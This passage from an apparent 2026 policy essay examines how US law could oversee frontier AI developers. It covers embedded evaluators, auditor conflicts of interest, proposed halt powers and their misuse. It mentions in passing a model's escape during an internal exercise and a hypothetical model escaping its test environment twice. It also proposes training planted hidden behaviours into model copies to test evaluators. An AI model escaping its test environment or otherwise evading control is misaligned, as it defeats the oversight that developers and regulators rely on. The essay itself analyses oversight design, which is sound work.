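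Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to staff. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a six-person team from the nonprofit METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of the team's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require the team to redact some sensitive findings. A company could misuse that power to hide embarrassing evidence while leaving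 the conclusion intact. Khan's suggestion for developers' own reports would help here too. The regulator would receive a confidential, unredacted copy, and somebody other than the company would settle disputes over redactions.

In earlier work, METR had access to information that Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. In a private version that METR read, the company added that it might plausibly have passed that mark. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The difference between the two versions could decide whether a law that applied once AI had doubled the pace of research would cover the company. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without most of the evidence.

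Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. A law could fix revocable access by giving evaluators a right to stay. It could do much less about friendships in a small field, although it could bar people from evaluating a company where a partner or housemate works.

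Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture could presumably switch to another programming tool, but it would have to weigh the cost of switching before writing a harsh report.

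Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public. Six people could check a claim such as "Our monitoring covers every agent that our staff run", but not one as broad as "Our models are safe".

### Why leniency might win

The case against evaluators whom developers hire themselves runs as follows:

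1. The developer chooses its evaluator and pays the fee.
2. The developer prefers an evaluator who will cause little trouble, and can guess which ones will.
3. Evaluators need clients to stay in business.
4. Lenient evaluators therefore get the work, and strict ones have to soften or close.

An evaluator could favor the company that pays it without lying, for example by offering three weeks of tests instead of ten or deciding not to pursue an odd result.

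In Illinois, where AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, Bullock expects a race to the bottom in which auditors compete to cause their customers the least difficulty. Only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. He blames the state's limited capacity to run a complicated auditing programme more than the wording of its law. Hashim reports that Bullock made the same objection to Anthropic's draft, predicting that auditors would offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

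Defenders of private evaluation can reply that an evaluator needs a reputation for honesty, since nobody would believe a firm that passes everyone. METR provides some evidence for this. In the spring it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access a few months later. But the bad review didn't stop Anthropic from selling anything, and a company that stood to lose a release might choose its next evaluator differently.

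Reputation is also a weak check on evaluators when disasters are rare. Suppose a strict report would cost an evaluator a $20 million contract, while being exposed as lenient would cost it $200 million in future business. Leniency is then more profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 10% (20 ÷ 200). If only an accident can expose a lenient report, that chance might be 1% or 2%. If the government re-checked one report in five, the chance would exceed 10% as long as the re-checkers caught more than half of the lenient reports they examined.

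Other remedies reduce a developer's power over its evaluator. Random assignment prevents the developer from choosing a friendly evaluator, and a pooled fund means that no single developer pays the bill. Anthropic's framework suggests both, along with government ratings of evaluators and a waiting period before their staff can take jobs at a developer. A nonprofit evaluator can also raise money from other sources, as METR did when it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it still depends on developers for access.

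### The Gujarat trial

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the best direct test of these remedies with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Certain highly polluting factories there must submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The factories chose and paid their auditors.

Gujarat already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

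The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw left 240 plants under the old system and put 233 under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
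- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The researchers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The researchers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

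Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the scheme. Some cheating continued under the new rules, with auditors reporting 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit when the true figure was 14%.

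Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the gap shrank to 0.11. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's threats were credible because it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the trial. Honest evaluations of AI would probably change developers' behavior less if developers expected no penalty.

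The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also think the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings, and re-checks do little if auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient.

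### Re-checking an AI evaluation

The Gujarat re-checks worked because there is an agreed way to measure pollution. The colleges used the same equipment at the same chimney and compared the two readings. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model can design a pathogen, the one that found the ability may have built a better scaffold, and the other may still have done honest work. Paying evaluators for agreement would make the problem worse, because each would have a reason to run the same standard tests and ignore anything unusual.

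There are agreed ways to check some facts about AI developers, including how many operations a training run took, when a waiting period began and whether a company handed over all its logs. The Gujarat design therefore suits rules on size and pace much better than a ban on capabilities.

The government could check evaluations of capabilities by planting flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An engineer could train a hidden dangerous behaviour into a copy of a model and give the copy to the evaluator. An evaluator who couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones would have to report both. The method wouldn't catch an evaluator who missed a kind of danger nobody thought to plant.

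Random assignment would also be weaker with so few firms. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If there were only three qualified AI evaluators, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting its favourite. It could also try to stay on good terms with all three by buying other services from them or hiring their staff.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. But the FAA has long delegated much of this certification to the manufacturers' own employees. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

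The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also found an inherent conflict of interest in the FAA's delegation of design checks to engineers whom Boeing paid and managed. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the engineers who did checks for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the engineers who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

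Outside evaluators should do better, since a METR employee doesn't need Anthropic's approval for a promotion. But the regulator could still end up as poorly informed as the FAA was. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the horizontal part of the tail about four times as far as first planned, and key FAA staff did not understand the change. AI developers change their models far more often. Evaluators should report significant changes directly to the agency, and the agency needs enough experts of its own to understand them.

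Flying became extremely safe under this system, which is a fair argument for delegation. But aviation regulators could draw on decades of accident investigations and detailed technical standards, and neither exists for frontier AI. Congress also tightened the system after the crashes, with a December 2020 law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it inside manufacturers and forbids companies to interfere with their work.

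### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are a closer parallel to AI evaluators because they are outside firms that compete for clients. Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into bonds chose which agencies would rate the bonds and paid their fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially recognized the agencies, but they still gave high ratings to bad bonds.

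A 2011 Senate investigation concluded that credit rating agencies had weakened their standards as they competed for business, and called the result a "race to the bottom". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. Some of those downgrades reflect honest errors about house prices, which most economists shared. Duflo and colleagues cite better evidence that payment mattered, from a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

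The Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign raters to certain bonds, so that banks could no longer choose their own. The final law only ordered a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never created the system. Legislators should expect similar resistance to randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers, though assignments for five developers would be easier to manage than assignments for thousands of bond issues.

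The same 2010 law made it easier to sue the rating agencies over ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote them. Some bond sales legally required a rating in those documents, so that part of the market stalled, and within days the SEC stopped enforcing the requirement. AI evaluators could also refuse to work if missing a danger might bankrupt them. Those that kept working could not pay for a catastrophe anyway, since even METR's $71 million would cover very little of the damage. A drafter could make evaluators liable for false or reckless reports but not for honest mistakes, and leave the developer liable for the harm itself.

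## Who may order a halt, and how the power can be misused

An evaluator can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else needs the power to shut it down, perhaps within hours, even if it is a company's most valuable product. A president could use the same power to punish a critic or protect a friend, so the law has to specify who holds it, what they must prove and who can overrule them.

### Licensing and blocking orders

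Licensing forbids a developer to build or release a model until the government approves it, while a blocking order stops a model that the law would otherwise allow. The two usually lead to the same result when the evidence is clear. When it isn't, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. A licence applicant normally has to show that its model is safe enough, so a model whose risks are unclear stays unreleased. To issue a blocking order, the government normally has to show that the model is too dangerous, so the same model can be released.

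Under American law, a company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. But a 1994 law lets companies sell most dietary supplements without approval, and the government has to prove that one is unsafe. In 1997, the Food and Drug Administration proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight. It didn't ban ephedra supplements until 2004, after reports had linked them to more than 100 deaths.

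Suppose a licensing agency approves a model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 5%, while a blocking agency can stop a model only by showing that the chance is above 50%. Both agencies would allow a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous and stop one with a 70% chance. The licensing agency would also stop a model with a 20% chance, but the blocking agency could not.

The probability of danger at which the government should stop a model depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *B* the harm from stopping a safe one. Stopping the model is better when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, or *p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*). A 50% test makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. If a wrong release does 99 times as much harm as a wrong halt, the government should stop any model with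 more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. People who expect a catastrophe will prefer licensing, or a blocking power that needs much weaker evidence than courts usually require.

The labels for these powers can mislead. A licence that takes effect automatically when the agency misses a deadline works much like a blocking power, because the agency has to act to stop the model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as keeping an advanced system out of interstate commerce until it meets safety criteria, which sounds like licensing. But in the U.S. Senate text, the programme's stated purpose is to supply Congress with data for later regulation. If a developer can comply by taking the tests, whatever the results, the bill requires testing but not a licence.

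CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. But the framework OpenAI published in June 2026 would not let the government's evaluator block a release.

Licensing is also more exposed to a free-speech challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that restricting the open release of a model, or customers' access to one, would be a prior restraint, although they think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let states license films only if the censor had to prove its case and get a prompt decision from a judge. If courts applied that rule to AI, licensing would work much like a blocking order, because the burden of proof would again fall on the government.

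### The MONITOR, FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills that would let the government stop a model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

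| | MONITOR | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard to meet | To meet government safety standards |
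| How the government stops a model | By refusing approval | By a blocking power | By the Commerce Secretary's order |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Of the three bills, only MONITOR has a full licensing system. SAFE is stricter in most other ways, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because July's escape happened during an internal exercise. SAFE is also the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

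SAFE gives the Commerce Secretary two powers with different triggers. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). In Hashim and colleagues' summary, the Secretary could also block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous. A model that might help terrorists make a pathogen next year could well be unacceptable without being an immediate danger. The emergency trigger fits a model that is already attacking hospitals much better than one that has just started to design its successor, because the only visible sign at that stage may be faster research.

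The July text of U.S. Congress' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) was more exact about the harm to be prevented. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A judge can count deaths and add up damage, but the "single incident" wording leaves a gap. A model that helped 200 separate criminals kill one person each might never cause an incident large enough to count. The text also calls for a developer's precautions to reach "acceptable levels", so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable.

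The SAFE sponsors promise due process as well as strong oversight. How much that protects a developer depends on how certain the Secretary must be, which court hears the appeal, and whether the order stays in force during the appeal. If Congress doesn't settle these points in the law, developers get only weak protection from general administrative law. In a formal hearing, an agency usually has to show that its case is more likely true than not, but many orders don't require a formal hearing. A court reviewing the order then asks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation, not whether the model is dangerous. An official with a plausible report could often win under that test even if most experts disagreed.

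The three bills differ in who would supply the official's evidence. Under SAFE, the government would write the standards, run the tests and issue the order, so an official who wanted a particular result could pressure the testers. Under MONITOR and FRONTIER, an official who invented a danger would have to explain away an outside organisation's report. But the outside organisations may be too friendly to the companies, so while this arrangement guards better than SAFE's against a hostile government, it guards less well against a dangerous developer.

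Under SAFE, the Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that the delay is very long given the pace of AI. In the meantime, the Secretary could stop models without any settled standards to judge them by.

Other proposals would give the power to somebody else. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade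 a court first.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Suppose Congress passed a law with only one sentence: "The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit any AI model that poses an unacceptable risk." The Secretary first uses it to block one model that helped testers design a pathogen, then to make every developer halve the computing it uses for research. Apart from the problem of fair notice, three lines of Supreme Court cases would affect these orders.

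The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from giving its lawmaking power to anyone else. In practice, Congress only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law on this ground since the 1930s. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the challengers objected that Congress had set no numerical limit on how much a federal agency could raise in charges for a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. The Court upheld the scheme six to three, because the law limited the agency to what was "sufficient" for purposes that Congress had described.

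"Unacceptable risk" gives less guidance than either of those laws, since it names no purpose and no level of protection, but it would probably survive a court challenge. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately in *Consumers' Research* that the doctrine has played a smaller role in national security, and the government would surely describe frontier AI as a national security matter. A court could also save the sentence by reading it narrowly. In a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, four justices read a workplace safety law as requiring the agency to find a significant risk before it acted. They thought a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. An AI company could ask for the same reading. If the court agreed, the Secretary would need an estimate of risk that nobody yet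 knows how to make reliably.

The major questions doctrine is a greater danger to the second order. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" to shift the country's electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of such economic and political importance. Although the invented sentence clearly lets the Secretary prohibit a model, it doesn't clearly authorise limits on an entire industry's research, so the order to halve research computing would probably fail.

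SAFE addresses this by stating the power explicitly. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A developer could still dispute the size of a limit, but it could hardly claim that Congress hadn't considered limits.

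The last of the three, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide the meaning for themselves. Under the old practice, the Secretary could have announced that "unacceptable" meant a 1% chance of a thousand deaths, and a court would probably have accepted it. Today a judge might read the word more strictly or more loosely, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree until the Supreme Court settled the matter. But the Court also said that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, with a word such as "appropriate". A court would therefore give more weight to the Secretary's judgment if the law said "a risk that the Secretary determines to be unacceptable" than if it said "an unacceptable risk".

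*Loper Bright* began when a federal agency required herring fishermen to pay for observers on their boats, although the law didn't clearly make them pay. If Congress wants AI developers to pay for embedded evaluators, it should write that into the law.

The Atomic Energy Act gives a regulator wide discretion over a dangerous technology. It lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission license reactors that give "adequate protection" to public health and safety, and leaves most of the details to the commission. Mark and Scher treat the Act as an administrative precedent for AI, and argue that an AI agency would have to be fast as well as flexible. The Act is a better precedent for licensing AI than for blocking it, because people have accepted since the 1950s that building a reactor requires permission.

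The wording that best survives these doctrines differs from the wording that best prevents abuse. The phrase "that the Secretary determines to be unacceptable" protects the Secretary's decisions from judges who know little about AI, and it does so equally well whether the Secretary is honest or dishonest.

### Misuse and capture

Misuse is when the holder of a power uses it for their own ends, such as punishing a critic, favouring an ally or seizing control of the technology. In regulatory capture, somebody else directs its use. A company that persuades the Secretary to block a rival's model has captured the Secretary. The Secretary misuses the power by blocking a model because its developer criticised the president, possibly against the wishes of every AI company. One order can involve both, for example if the rival is also a critic.

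The distinction affects the remedy. Bans on lobbying and rules that stop officials from taking industry jobs reduce capture, but they don't restrain a president who wants obedience from the companies rather than jobs or money.

Licensing makes it easy to punish a company, because an official can delay its application indefinitely without giving a reason, while a power to block models makes it easy to favour a company by not acting against it. Either power can also help a government take control of the technology. An official could offer to approve a model, or to lift an order against it, if the developer let the intelligence agencies use it for six months before anyone else. A law could forbid conditions unrelated to the danger the official has identified, but a company that badly wanted approval might agree to them in private.

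### What the US executive did in 2026

The dispute between the US government and Anthropic began over military contracts, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. The company wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Axios reported that in March the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

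Anthropic sued, arguing that the government had violated its constitutional rights. Later in March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation, finding that it was probably retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. These were early rulings on whether the designations could stay in force during the lawsuits, so neither settled what the government may ultimately do.

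An army doesn't have to buy from a supplier that limits how it fights, and the government could reasonably worry that such a contractor might object in the middle of an operation. But labeling the supplier a threat went well beyond ending a contract. The government could have bought from somebody else instead, and OpenAI had already signed a deal.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns as director of CAISI in April, an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Bullock points out that Anthropic also got no due process over June's export-control order.

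The June order is harder to judge than the March designation. Anthropic's Mythos model could find serious security flaws in common software, so even an administration with no grudge against the company might have wanted to restrict its models. The White House also pressed OpenAI for restrictions, which suggests that punishing Anthropic wasn't its only motive. But the government was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic and resolved the matter through informal negotiations, so outsiders have little evidence of whether the order was a precaution or a punishment.

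The same month, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Participation is voluntary, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) describes this as voluntary collaboration with developers.

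In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach. If they are right, developers already need something like permission to release a model.

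The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls the arrangement functionally equivalent to licensing. It objects that Trump has no explicit authority from Congress for it, and that the White House decides in near-total secrecy which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the company may release it.

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't by itself create a new legal duty for private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence agencies and has no general power to approve commercial products.

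The administration doesn't need such a power if companies comply anyway, and they have reasons to. The June order showed that the Commerce Department can use export controls to take a model off the market within days. A company that refused a voluntary review would also risk its government contracts. A company that agrees to an informal request has no order to challenge, because courts normally review only an agency's final decisions.

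A licensing law such as MONITOR would give the government more formal power than the informal system does. But it would be better in one important way, because a developer could find out what the standard was and ask a judge whether the government had followed it. Supporters of the informal system can answer that it started within months, while Congress has passed nothing.

### One clause in the hands of two administrations

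A slightly fuller version of the invented law reads: "The Secretary of Commerce may prohibit the release or use of any AI model that poses an unacceptable risk to public safety or national security." In this example, one administration wants to slow AI down, its successor wants to beat China, and each has to deal with three models.

| Model | Administration that wants to slow AI | Administration that wants to beat China |
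|---|---|---|
| Does half of its developer's research with little supervision | Blocks it, because people could lose control of it | Allows it, because falling behind China is the greater risk |
| Passes every safety test, but its developer won't let the army use it for surveillance | Delays it until the developer promises not to replace workers | Blocks it, because the army needs reliable suppliers |
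| Escaped from its test environment twice, and its developer is a large donor to the president | Accepts the developer's assurance that it has fixed the fault | Accepts the developer's assurance that it has fixed the fault |

A government lawyer could defend all six decisions under the clause. The first row is ordinary politics, since voters may choose a government that fears AI or one that fears China. The other two rows are misuse. The cautious administration misuses the clause as well, because a promise about jobs doesn't make the model any safer.

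A law could replace "unacceptable risk" with the definition in FRONTIER's July text, which requires a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That would change the second row, because neither refusing to help with surveillance nor replacing accountants kills 50 people. But the narrower wording would also make the first model harder to stop, because the cautious administration would have to connect automated research to a particular kind of disaster. A drafter worried about both problems could list automated research as a separate ground for an order, with its own measure, as SAFE's clause on the growth of capabilities begins to do.

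The third row doesn't change, because the Secretary "may" prohibit a model and so may also leave it alone. Writing "shall" instead would help less than it seems, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should normally presume they can't review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Congress can overcome the presumption with a specific duty, such as requiring a published decision within ten days of any escape. A developer will complain if its model is wrongly blocked, but if the government wrongly leaves a model running, nobody in particular has a reason to sue until it hurts somebody. SAFE would make developers liable to third parties for unintended actions by their models, so at least the victims wouldn't depend on the Secretary.

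### Preemption and the states

State governments are another check on a federal official who won't act, unless Congress preempts state laws, meaning that it overrides them with a federal law on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". Hashim and colleagues consider it a remarkable political shift that none of the three December bills includes preemption.

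Earlier drafts took the opposite approach. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act's three-year bar on state laws covered only model development, so states could still have regulated deployment, distribution and use. California could then have restricted the sale of a model but could not have imposed SB 27's cap on research computing. That division would work poorly if the worst dangers arise before release. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would have given the federal government power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

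The case for preemption is that frontier developers sell the same model everywhere. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July version of FRONTIER, praised it for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). So far, few states have frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in three states, California, New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Companies can publish one safety framework for all three. Conflicting halts would be much more burdensome, because a company with a single research team can't train a model in some states and not others.

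States can misuse this power too. A governor who disliked a chatbot's politics could look for a safety reason to ban it, and if the state were large enough, the company might change the model for the whole country.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes a compromise. A weak federal law should preempt no state laws, while a strong one could preempt them only for the function Congress had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Companies that complied with the strong law should still be open to lawsuits under state law. This would avoid duplicate tests while leaving states able to act on other dangers, but it wouldn't help if an administration refused to enforce the federal law. Congress could address that by letting the states' testing powers revive whenever the federal agency missed its deadlines.

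Omitting a preemption clause from a bill doesn't fully protect the states, because courts can still set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. A developer with a federal licence would argue that a state can't forbid what the federal government has approved. A licensing law such as MONITOR therefore needs an express clause saying that federal approval doesn't prevent a state from imposing stricter rules.

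### What safeguards cost in speed

A drafter can make misuse harder by requiring reasons, judges, deadlines or votes. The delays below are guesses for an urgent case.

| Safeguard | Delay before the model stops | When it costs most |
|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | A day or two | Much of the evidence is secret |
| Court approval before the order | One to four weeks | The judge has to hear rival experts |
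| Court review after the order | None | The order was wrong, and the developer loses weeks |
| Order that expires after 60 days | None | The agency must prove its case again while it tests newer models |
| Sunset clause for the whole law | None until the law lapses | Congress misses the date |
| Vote by five commissioners | A few days | Too few commissioners are in office to hold a valid vote |

Published reasons help mostly because a judge can compare them with the record. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question from the national census. The Secretary of Commerce had said the question would help enforce voting rights law, but the documents showed that he already wanted it when he went looking for a reason. A judge could likewise catch a Secretary who used biosecurity as a pretext to block a critic's model, if the law required the department to keep its test results and correspondence.

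Secret evidence weakens this safeguard, and AI cases will often involve it. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. An appeals court held in 2014 that the company should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it, but it wouldn't review the president's final judgement about national security. An AI law could go further by letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence on the developer's behalf.

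Requiring court approval before an order gives the best protection but takes the most time. Four weeks is a long time if thousands of agents are using the model for research. Under mine safety law, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out at once, and the mine's operator can appeal afterwards. An AI order could work the same way for, say, 14 days, and then lapse unless a judge extended it. The developer of a safe model would lose two weeks, about as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait.

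A waiting period also reduces the delay caused by requiring court approval for a halt. If the law already keeps a new model out of research for 75 days, the government can use that time to persuade a judge, so the court case doesn't delay a halt to research use. It might still delay a halt to public sales, since a waiting period like SB 27's lets the developer serve customers in the meantime.

An expiry date on each order prevents an official from keeping a critic's model blocked simply by doing nothing. A sunset clause, which ends the whole law on a set date unless Congress renews it, limits how long a bad law can last, but it is dangerous if the hazard outlasts the law. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew the programme under which the Department of Homeland Security inspected high-risk chemical plants for protection against terrorism, even though the chemicals were still there. If an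 AI halt could lapse this way, developers might prepare a forbidden training run and wait for the halt to end. Congress could instead let the power to issue new orders expire but keep existing orders in force until a court had reviewed them.

A fixed term by itself does little to make an official less dependent on the president who chose them. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. Senate confirmation at least makes a president defend the choice in public. Under FRONTIER's July version, the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the Under Secretary in charge of frontier AI without Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* attributes this to a quirk of drafting, because an earlier draft had given the same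 work to a director whom the Secretary appointed.

### Whether the president can remove commissioners

Congress has long tried to protect some regulators from presidential pressure by putting several commissioners from both parties in charge and letting the president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on removal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). If such a commission regulated AI, a president who wanted to block a critic's model would need to persuade a majority of commissioners he couldn't dismiss for refusing.

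The Court has since greatly expanded the president's power to dismiss agency officials. In 2020 it held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal at will. In 2025 it let Trump keep members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Federal Trade Commission out of office while they challenged their dismissals. The same year, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the body that an AI licensing commission would probably resemble most. Sunstein's doubt that Congress could make an AI commission independent of the president is therefore well founded.

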